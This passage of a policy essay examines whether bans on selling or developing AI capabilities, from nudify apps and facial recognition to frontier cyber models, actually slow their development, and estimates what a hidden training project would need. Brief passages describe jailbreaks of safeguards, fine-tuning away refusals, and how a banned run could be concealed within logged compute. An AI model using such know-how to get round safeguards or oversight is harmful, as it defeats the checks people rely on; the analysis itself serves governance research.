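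*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure displacement. It studies two events in the spring of 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and a week later MrDeepfakes, the largest known site for sharing them, closed after losing a critical service provider. For three other sites, the researchers used the combined activity in ordinary pornography sections to forecast activity in the deepfake sections had neither event happened. Actual activity was higher than the forecast. One site gained about 737 posts a week and 111 newly active contributors, and a 4chan board where people mostly request fake nudes gained about 3,300 posts.

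Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking. Their data are good evidence against a large overall decline, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the increase. Image generators were getting better and cheaper at the time, which would have increased fake images relative to ordinary pornography anyway. Growth on the first site had begun in March, before either event. The law targeted publication, so it was not a direct test of a sales ban.

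xAI, a company with a reputation to protect, behaved differently when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs in the winter of 2025–26. It restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards five days later. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were from late December to 11 January, and only about 15,000 were from March. Some users may have gone to specialist sites, but removing the capability from a mainstream product made it much harder to find.

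### Who improves the technique

The images kept improving despite all of this. Early fakes relied on face-swapping programs that took considerable skill to use, as *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) recounts. Diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing random noise, then made it easy for anyone to create them. By mid-2025 a growing number of sites could turn one photograph into a short explicit video, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*.

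The sellers did little of the basic research behind these advances. Most nudify tools adapt a general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a sharp increase in models for making deepfakes in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Most of the models that imitate celebrities were made by adjusting an existing model with a small number of pictures, which takes little computing power. Sellers can therefore get a better product by waiting for the next public release of a general-purpose model.

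Nudify companies that expect less revenue may well cut their research, as demand-pull theory predicts, but their budgets hardly affect how quickly the images improve. The companies that train the underlying models earn their money from lawful uses such as advertising and design, and would lose almost nothing if every nudify site closed.

### The EU ban of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not put a system on the EU market to generate such material, or put one there without reasonable measures to prevent it. The rules also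 cover those who deploy such a system. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The requirement for reasonable safety measures means the ban can cover a general image editor, not only apps that advertise the service. It is less clear how far the ban covers models that people download and run themselves. The Next Web argues that banning one app leaves the capability available on Hugging Face, where an audit found that only 3% of the tools examined moderated their output. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) asked the EU in October to cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

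*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The sites mainly asked users to tick a box confirming that they had consent. When ten sites were tested with a photorealistic picture of an invented person, none refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because an invented person cannot withhold consent, but it gives little reason to trust their safeguards. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

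One site operating under Estonian law appeared to have gone offline. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of nudification tools. Pressure on app stores has worked before. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches found none in June.

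These observations cover only the first days of the ban and cannot show its effect. Comparing traffic from the EU with traffic from elsewhere over the following months would be useful, although some Europeans would hide their location. In October, 6.3 million of the leading sites' 38 million visits, about a sixth, came from the EU. Even perfect enforcement would therefore leave these sellers with most of their visitors, unless it also led their hosting and payment companies to drop them worldwide.

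### The AI Act's earlier prohibitions

Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that the nudify ban adds to the eight practices the AI Act has prohibited since February 2025. These include scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school from their faces, voices or other biometric data. Violations have been punishable by fines since August 2025.

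It is hard to find documented cases in which a company withdrew a product and cited these prohibitions as the reason. The best-known exits from emotion recognition came before the bans. HireVue, an American company that sells video interviewing software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Microsoft said in June 2022 that it would retire tools that claimed to infer emotions from faces, citing doubts about the science and concerns about privacy. The EU had proposed its law in April 2021, so Microsoft may have been anticipating it, but critics had been attacking the technology for years. The ban seems to have targeted a product that respectable sellers were already giving up.

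The ban also leaves vendors considerable room to sell similar software for permitted uses. It exempts medical and safety uses, so an employer may still be able to monitor a driver for tiredness. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions but may use it on customers, subject to other rules. A vendor can therefore keep nearly the same software and change the buyer's instructions. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Researchers have kept publishing on emotion recognition, but nobody seems to have compared the field's progress in Europe with its progress elsewhere since the ban.

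### Clearview's police customers

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and let customers search them for a matching face. Its early users included retailers, banks and police forces. Civil liberties groups sued under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects biometric data. In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to permanently deny most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to deal with Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years.

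The settlement banned sales that Clearview had already largely stopped making. In May 2020, while facing lawsuits, the company told a court that it was cancelling the accounts of all non-government customers. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but the settlement itself cost Clearview little existing revenue. The company could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. It could also sell private companies its matching software without the database, and it announced such a product later in the month it settled.

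Clearview survived on government customers. The company says its database grew from about 20 billion images around the time of the settlement to more than 50 billion by 2024. In September 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave it a $3.75 million contract. A separate class action gave the people in its database a claim to 23% of the company, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. Lawyers valued that share at about $52 million, which implies a value of $225 million for the company. Investors had valued it at $130 million in 2021.

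Facial recognition in general also kept improving. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit, found that the best software failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The Japanese company NEC later reported that its error rate in NIST's tests was 0.22% in 2021 and 0.07% in 2025, both for searches among 12 million people. Between 2018 and 2021, IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon stopped selling its software to American police, and several American cities banned their own agencies from using the technology.

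We can't conclude from these numbers that the restrictions had no effect, because accuracy might have improved even faster without them. But the restrictions covered only a small part of demand. Airports, phone makers, border agencies and foreign governments, including China's, kept buying. The Clearview settlement did not limit work on algorithms, so there was little reason to expect it to slow that work.

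### Commercial spyware

Spyware that breaks into phones is a close comparison because private firms develop it and governments buy it, though it is not mainly an AI product. In November 2021 the United States put two Israeli vendors, NSO Group and Candiru, on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. In 2024 the United States imposed visa bans and financial sanctions on people in the spyware trade.

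NSO suffered badly at first. Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could export hacking tools from 102 to 37. In 2022 a possible sale of NSO's technology to the American defence contractor L3Harris collapsed after the White House objected, and NSO laid off about 100 employees. But its technical work continued. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that NSO's customers used at least three new methods of breaking into iPhones in 2022, none of which required the owner to click on anything. Some of this work may have begun before the restrictions, but the company could still deploy new attacks.

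The available counts do not show that the spyware market as a whole shrank. A 2024 survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, identified 435 companies, investors and individuals connected with spyware, including 49 vendors and 95 investors. Its 2025 update raised the total to 561 and the number of American investors from 11 to 31. These counts are cumulative and go back to 1992, so part of the increase reflects better research. They cannot show how many firms were active in a given year, but they give no sign that American investors had withdrawn.

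American policy toward spyware vendors also became less hostile. In 2025 ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another Israeli-founded vendor, which an American private equity firm had bought. American investors took control of NSO the same year. As with cluster munitions, companies could recover when an important government wanted the product. Once the US government was a customer, investors who had avoided spyware because of its disapproval had less reason to stay away.

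### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Companies may not offer therapy there unless a licensed professional provides it, and professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Professionals may still use AI for paperwork and some other support. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

At least one provider left Illinois. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, blocked new users there and showed them a message urging them to write to their legislators. Another company, Earkick, stayed but changed how it described its product. Its co-founder told the Associated Press that it had dropped medical terms from its marketing, and it began calling the product a chatbot for self-care instead of an "empathetic AI counselor".

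Illinois has about 4% of the American population, so a national company would lose few customers by leaving it. Slingshot kept offering Ash in other states. People in Illinois could also discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot not marketed as a therapist. Like the models behind nudify apps, the language models behind these products improved because their developers had many other customers.

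At least one company left this market for reasons other than a ban. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed in June 2025, before Illinois acted. Its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Woebot mostly used answers its staff had written in advance, and the regulator had no settled way to assess the newer language models. An approval process that a small company cannot afford may take a product off the market as effectively as a ban.

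### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in San Francisco. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

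San Francisco's city attorney used the state's Unfair Competition Law against the nudify sites too, but his case was easier to make because he could point to specific laws against deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a city sue on the public's behalf, whereas private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend its own resources responding to the practice, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing a powerful model is an unlawful or unfair business practice, even though no statute forbids it outright.

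The kind of order they want would ban development at five companies but could let them keep selling the models they already have. The Illinois law does almost the reverse, restricting a service but letting anyone improve the model behind it.

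## Whether a sales ban would slow the development of an AI capability

The models behind nudify apps and therapy chatbots kept improving because their developers had plenty of other customers. The same may be true of more dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or predicting how a genetic change will affect a virus. How much a sales ban slows the development of such a capability depends on whether developers need the revenue from selling it or it comes from general training that other customers pay for.

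### A simple investment rule

In Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research, each category of drug has to earn back the money spent on it. AI developers can spread their costs more widely. Once a company has decided to train a general-purpose model, a particular capability only has to justify its extra cost, meaning the additional data, testing and engineering that the company would not otherwise pay for. The company does the extra work if

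S + V > C

where S is what customers pay for the capability, V is what the company gains by using it internally, and C is the extra cost. A sales ban reduces S to zero, so the work continues only if V alone is larger than C.

The two cases below use invented figures, in millions of dollars. In both, general training costs 1,000 and the model earns 2,850 from other uses.

| | Specialised capability | By-product of general training |
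|---|---|---|
| Sales before the ban | 150 | 150 |
| Internal value | 0 | 20 |
| Extra cost | 100 | 5 |
| Net gain before the ban | 50 | 165 |
| Net gain after the ban | −100 | 15 |
| Does the extra work continue? | No | Yes |

In the first case, the company would lose 100 by continuing to develop the capability, so it stops. In the second, it continues because it still gains 15 from using the capability itself. General training earns 1,850 more than it costs in both cases, so it continues in both. Even in the first case, the next general model may therefore be somewhat better at the banned task, although nobody paid for that improvement.

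### Which capabilities need extra work

Some capabilities need work that general training does not include. Facial recognition requires huge collections of faces, preferably filmed from several angles. A therapy product may need clinical testing and official approval. Software that runs a power station has to work with that station's equipment. A sales ban on any of these would remove most of the money for the extra work, unless a government or the developer wanted the result.

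Recent evidence suggests that much of an AI model's hacking ability comes with general skill. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, programs that use such flaws to attack a computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

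Customers would pay for most of those improvements even if nobody could sell a hacking tool. Carlini and colleagues point out that the same progress makes a model better at both repairing and attacking software.

Another company reached a similar level within weeks. OpenAI released its general model GPT-5.5 later in April, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security testing found it nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. The research group Epoch AI notes that sceptics have made a similar comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The close timing fits the idea that hacking skill comes with general progress, although both companies may have used similar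 security training.

Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, disputes Anthropic's explanation. He thinks this kind of skill depends mainly on well-designed training tasks and good data, and less on computing power and model size. In such training, a model attempts a task many times and a computer checks each attempt. If he is right, the extra cost is larger than Anthropic's account implies, and losing sales would matter more. But he also expects open-source developers to reproduce the methods soon, so the cost may still be modest. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because a task that teaches a model to debug ordinary code can closely resemble one that teaches it to find security flaws.

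Both could be partly right if general training provides a high starting level and specialised work adds to it. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a cybersecurity model, released in November 2026, that was trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. A company would have less reason to pay for that training if it could not sell the result. A sales ban might therefore stop GPT‑6 Cyber's successor but barely change the hacking skill of the next general model.

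In biology, too, a sales ban would remove companies' reason to improve the specialised protein models they sell, but general-purpose models might still develop similar abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A year later, Anthropic tested newer models on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

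Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not show that general training is enough for harder biological work. Someone designing a useful or dangerous virus would also have to make it and test it in a laboratory, and better reasoning may reduce that work but does not remove it.

### When the state replaces private customers

A government can replace some of the private demand that a ban removes, as police and immigration agencies did for Clearview. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides more systematic evidence, matching 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to an official register of new software. A firm that works for the police often gets access to surveillance video and can use algorithms trained on that video in other products, such as software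 that tracks shoppers.

Beraja and colleagues compared firms that had all won contracts from public security agencies. Comparing them with firms that had no contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose the better firms. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought an above-median number of surveillance cameras per resident, and data-scarce otherwise. They measured how each firm's output changed after its first contract.

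| Extra products over three years, data-rich compared with data-scarce contracts | Number | Increase on the level before the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government software | 2.9 | 51.9% |

The two groups had followed similar paths before their contracts, which suggests that the data caused the difference. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, and when they controlled for the contract's value and local wealth. However, the measure counts new products and upgrades, and a firm can release more software without making its face matching more accurate.

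A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to measuring the effect of demand. It looked at contracts that public security agencies awarded after local political unrest, which tended to make the authorities buy more facial recognition. Within two years of their first such contract, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included commercial software, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting.

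Under the investment rule, a police contract encourages development by adding to sales and by supplying data that lowers the extra cost. In the first worked case, a government order worth 120 would keep the specialised work going after private sales had ended. A ban that exempts the government may therefore do little to reduce development and instead redirect it towards surveillance.

However, neither study involved a ban. The firms could sell to shops and other private customers throughout, and that market was presumably one reason they developed commercial software. If a ban had closed it, the extra commercial products would have had no legal buyers, and firms without a government contract might have shut down.

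### Restricted releases in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 kept a capability from most customers while development continued. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and open-source developers who used it to protect important software. In June it launched two versions of a new model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity restrictions lifted, went to a small group of vetted users.

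More than 95% of early Fable sessions never triggered the restrictions, according to Anthropic. Sessions don't measure revenue, and some people may have avoided the product because of the limits. Still, the figure is some evidence that the company could withhold these capabilities and keep selling most of what the model could do. In the worked cases, the banned capability is likewise assumed to provide only 5% of total sales.

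Anthropic continued to improve the restricted version. Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI, and cost less than half as much. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to a security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Its successor, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

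OpenAI also limited access to some of its models. In May, two weeks after releasing GPT‑5.5, it announced a limited preview of a cybersecurity version in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The most trusted users got a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, so in this case the company was mainly controlling access to skills the general model already had. In June it restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber also went first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

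These cases show that development can continue when a company sells a capability to very few people. They are weaker evidence about a complete sales ban, because the approved customers still paid and Anthropic planned to widen access. A company that expected never to sell the capability might have spent less on improving it.

### Why internal use weakens a sales ban

A developer can also benefit from a model it doesn't sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. People in both companies have discussed keeping future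 frontier models for internal use only, and some have questioned whether to train new ones at all.

Internal value is probably highest for skill at AI research. A model that writes better code or plans better experiments can help its developer build the next model, which may then be better at the same work. If that help cut the cost of general training by only 2%, it would be worth 20 in the worked example, more than the extra cost of 5. A ban on selling AI research assistants would still let developers use them internally, which may speed up development more than selling them would.

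In a small example of this kind of work from an Anthropic project, Mythos 5 worked largely autonomously for more than a week to design and train another AI model, which recognises cells that do the same job in different animal species. The new model outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. But it was a specialised biology model, so its success reveals little about how much Mythos 5 could contribute to developing its own successor.

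A company can also sell what a model produces without selling access to the model. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong drug candidates. A rule against offering advanced biological design to customers might not stop a company from using it to develop and sell a drug. Mills describes a similar idea, in which companies keep their best models internal and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

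Developers may even get more out of a model than their customers do. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview's performance in simulated cyberattacks kept rising as it used more computing, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A company with large data centres can run many long attempts. But it can't sell the computing that its own staff use, so internal use has a cost even when the model already exists.

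A sales ban would remove nearly all of an AI laboratory's reason to spend extra money on capabilities it has little use for internally, such as making fake nude images or imitating a stranger's voice. If a capability is useful internally, the laboratory may keep developing it but improve it more slowly, because internal use provides less varied feedback than a large public market, where customers try a product on tasks its developers did not think of.

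### How a sales ban could still change priorities

Even a capability that survives a ban can develop more slowly. The investment rule treats the extra work as a single decision, but developers also decide how far to take a capability. Suppose the company in the second case could spend another 60 to improve its by-product further, which would add 70 in sales and 10 in internal value. Before the ban, this is worth doing because the company gains 80 for 60. After the ban, it would gain only 10, so it would keep the capability it had and put the money into something else.

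Legal and reputational risks could have a larger effect than lost sales. The second company gains only 15 from its extra work after the ban. If that work also created a 1% yearly chance of a lawsuit or scandal costing 2,000, the expected loss would be 20 a year, and the company would do better to stop. However, stopping would not remove whatever skill comes from general training, so the company might also have to pay to suppress or control it.

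Anthropic's preparations for Fable 5 suggest that controlling a capability can take staff away from other work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from various teams. Some of those people might otherwise have been making the model more capable. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company had postponed part of a recent model's general training to allow for more security. It did so for safety reasons, though, so the case provides little evidence of how a company would respond to losing sales.

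A ban would have a much larger effect if it applied to the general model. In the worked example, training the general model remains profitable unless its other sales fall by more than 1,850, or about 65%. A company might choose a smaller or later training run well before that point. Investors could also react before any sales were lost, because they help pay for today's training in the hope of later revenue.

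Whether a narrow sales ban slows the development of a capability may depend on how strictly it defines selling that capability. The EU's nudify ban requires reasonable safety measures, and a similar rule on hacking would probably let a company sell a general model with classifiers. A law that required the capability to be completely unavailable would be much harder to satisfy. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. In a short initial test, the AI Security Institute made progress towards a wide-ranging jailbreak for Fable 5. If no safeguard were good enough, the company would have to remove the capability or take the model off the market.

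An order that appears limited can affect every user. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added a new safeguard.

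The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So it restricted use inside the laboratory, which an ordinary sales ban would not do. The suspension was too short to show how much such a rule would slow research. A longer one would give the company a strong reason to move the work to employees still allowed to use the models.

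## Whether banned AI development would continue in secret or abroad

A rule that applies inside the laboratory, as the June export order did, comes close to a development ban. The companies it covered would have to stop development, and its effect would depend on who else could do the work. Someone would almost certainly try, but it is less clear whether a hidden or foreign developer could match what the lawful companies would have built. If a secret project reproduced a 2026 model in 2030, the model might still be dangerous, but the ban would have delayed it by four years.

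### What a hidden developer needs

A large training run takes chips, electricity, staff, data and money. Suppose a project performs 10^26 operations in 100 days on B300s, a recent Nvidia AI chip, and each chip performs 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. The project would need roughly 12,900 chips, which with cooling might draw 26 megawatts, as much as 20,000 American homes. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so the computing would cost about $220 million.

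Chips and power are the easiest of these to see. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and governments can put pressure on them. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of Huawei, a Chinese company that the United States cut off from advanced chips in 2020. The chips were made in Taiwan, but the manufacturer relied on American equipment. A 26-megawatt data centre also shows up in the electricity company's records and on satellite images. But someone looking from outside can't tell whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

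A hidden project might not need to buy new chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. These are essentially the five companies in the San Francisco lawsuit, so an order against them would probably leave most of the world's AI chips with other users. But those chips are scattered and presumably in use, so a hidden project would have to outbid or deceive their current users to gather 12,900 of them.

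The other inputs are harder to observe. Training text fits on ordinary disks. A bill of $220 million would deter most criminals but few large governments. Few people have trained a frontier model, so former colleagues might notice if dozens of them disappeared from public work. Insiders may also reveal the work, as Mirzayanov and Pasechnik revealed secret Soviet weapons programmes.

Banned AI development may be easiest to hide in a lawful company's own data centre. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job their chips do, so that auditors can check how much computing goes into making models more capable. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of chips were doing mislabelled work, a company with 500,000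 chips could hide 30,000, more than twice the number in the example. Auditors would probably notice if a whole company went back to frontier research, but they might miss one large training run.

### Adapting a model that is already public

A developer who starts from an open-weight model needs far less computation than one who trains a model from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to a common rule of thumb. Adapting a model of 70 billion parameters with 100 million tokens of new text therefore takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, over two million times fewer than 10^26. A single B300 could perform that many operations in about 13 hours, although the model would need several chips to fit in memory.

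No government could reliably detect small-scale AI development, which is how most nudify tools came about. A ban on developing these tools would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on writing a particular kind of story, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

However, adapting a weak model with a few thousand examples is unlikely to make it a strong one, though it may bring out a skill the model nearly had or remove its habit of refusing. For capabilities that depend on general skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software, someone still has to train a better model first. A development ban might therefore stop the next open-weight model without preventing people from misusing those already released.

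Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated distillation of American models. This saves a follower much of the cost of original research. But the follower needs access to a better model, so if the leading companies stopped building and selling such models, their imitators would soon run out of new answers to copy.

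### How quickly the requirements fall

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations now would need 10^26 / 6³, or about 4.6 × 10^23, after three years. The table applies this rate to the training run above, holding chips and prices constant.

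| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 12,900 | 26 MW | $220 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,100 | 4.3 MW | $37 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 360 | 0.7 MW | $6 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 60 | 0.1 MW | $1 million |

Sixty of these chips fit in a single rack. With them, a small firm could attempt a project that only a government or a very large company could attempt today, and the hardware would be too small to detect by satellite.

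The real decline may be slower for a hidden project. The table covers only the final training run, not the experiments and failures before it. In an older forecast by CNAS, a Washington think tank, the cost of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or only about fourfold a year, even with cheaper hardware included. Tom Davidson also notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A hidden project with a few hundred chips might therefore gain much less than sixfold a year.

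The ban would also affect the rate itself, because the companies it stopped are among those making the improvements. Suppose a hidden project has 1/R of the computing power that the lawful leaders had on the day of the ban, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The project catches up with where the leaders stopped after

years = ln R / ln g

A secret or foreign project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would need 2.6 years to catch up if efficiency still improved sixfold a year, but 6.6 years if the rate dropped to twofold. Research would not stop, since people can test many algorithmic ideas on a few chips. How much it would slow without the big laboratories is probably the most important unknown in the argument.

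If only some countries banned AI development, developers elsewhere could legally keep advancing. Efficiency gains help both legal and secret projects, so they don't close the gap between them. If the leading legal developers also tripled their computing each year while a secret project's stayed the same, their advantage would grow from 100-fold to 2,700-fold in three years. Unreleased models put the leaders even further ahead. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an unreleased model Anthropic had in November scored well above Fable 5.2, its best public model.

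A hidden project that falls further behind the frontier may still be dangerous, depending on its purpose. The gap matters to an army that wants better AI than its rival has. But someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, and the cost of such a model falls every year, even as the frontier advances.

### What happens to compute thresholds

Lawmakers have used training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that it was the most suitable measure available because it correlates with capability and regulators can quantify it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an American framework set its threshold at 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

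On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 operations, some with far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

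Lowering the threshold helps only briefly. At a rate of sixfold a year, progress offsets a tenfold reduction in about 15 months. Each reduction also covers more small developers and harmless models, so inspectors have more places to visit and less reason to suspect any one of them.

Epoch AI points out a second problem with current rules, which often don't count computing done outside the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That stage took 90% to 99% of the computing when the EU drafted its law, but developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from text that other models have written.

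The disclosure worried supporters of an international slowdown, since many of their plans rely on watching large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for such plans. The LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" does not rule out that the strongest models used more. Nesov guessed that a model as good as the first Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest methods. If so, inspectors could find such a project today, though perhaps not in two years.

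One alternative is to measure a model's loss, which reflects how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures in response. A limit on loss would not weaken as training became cheaper. But only the developer can measure it, so it suits companies that have agreed to cooperate and does not help find a company that is developing AI in secret.

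### Telling a banned system from a lawful one

To enforce a ban, inspectors must find the chips and recognise what they are doing. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared 24 weapon technologies to see when the difficulty of recognising a technology's use defeats arms control. Some technologies changed over time, so the comparison has 29 cases. They asked how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. Governments need closer inspections when the versions look alike, but those inspections reveal more secrets when the technology is widespread.

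| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970 | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites after 1970 |

Long-range missiles show why it matters whether other countries can tell a weapon from similar civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, so the United States could use satellite pictures to tell them from space rockets, and the two governments reached a deal that did not require inspectors.

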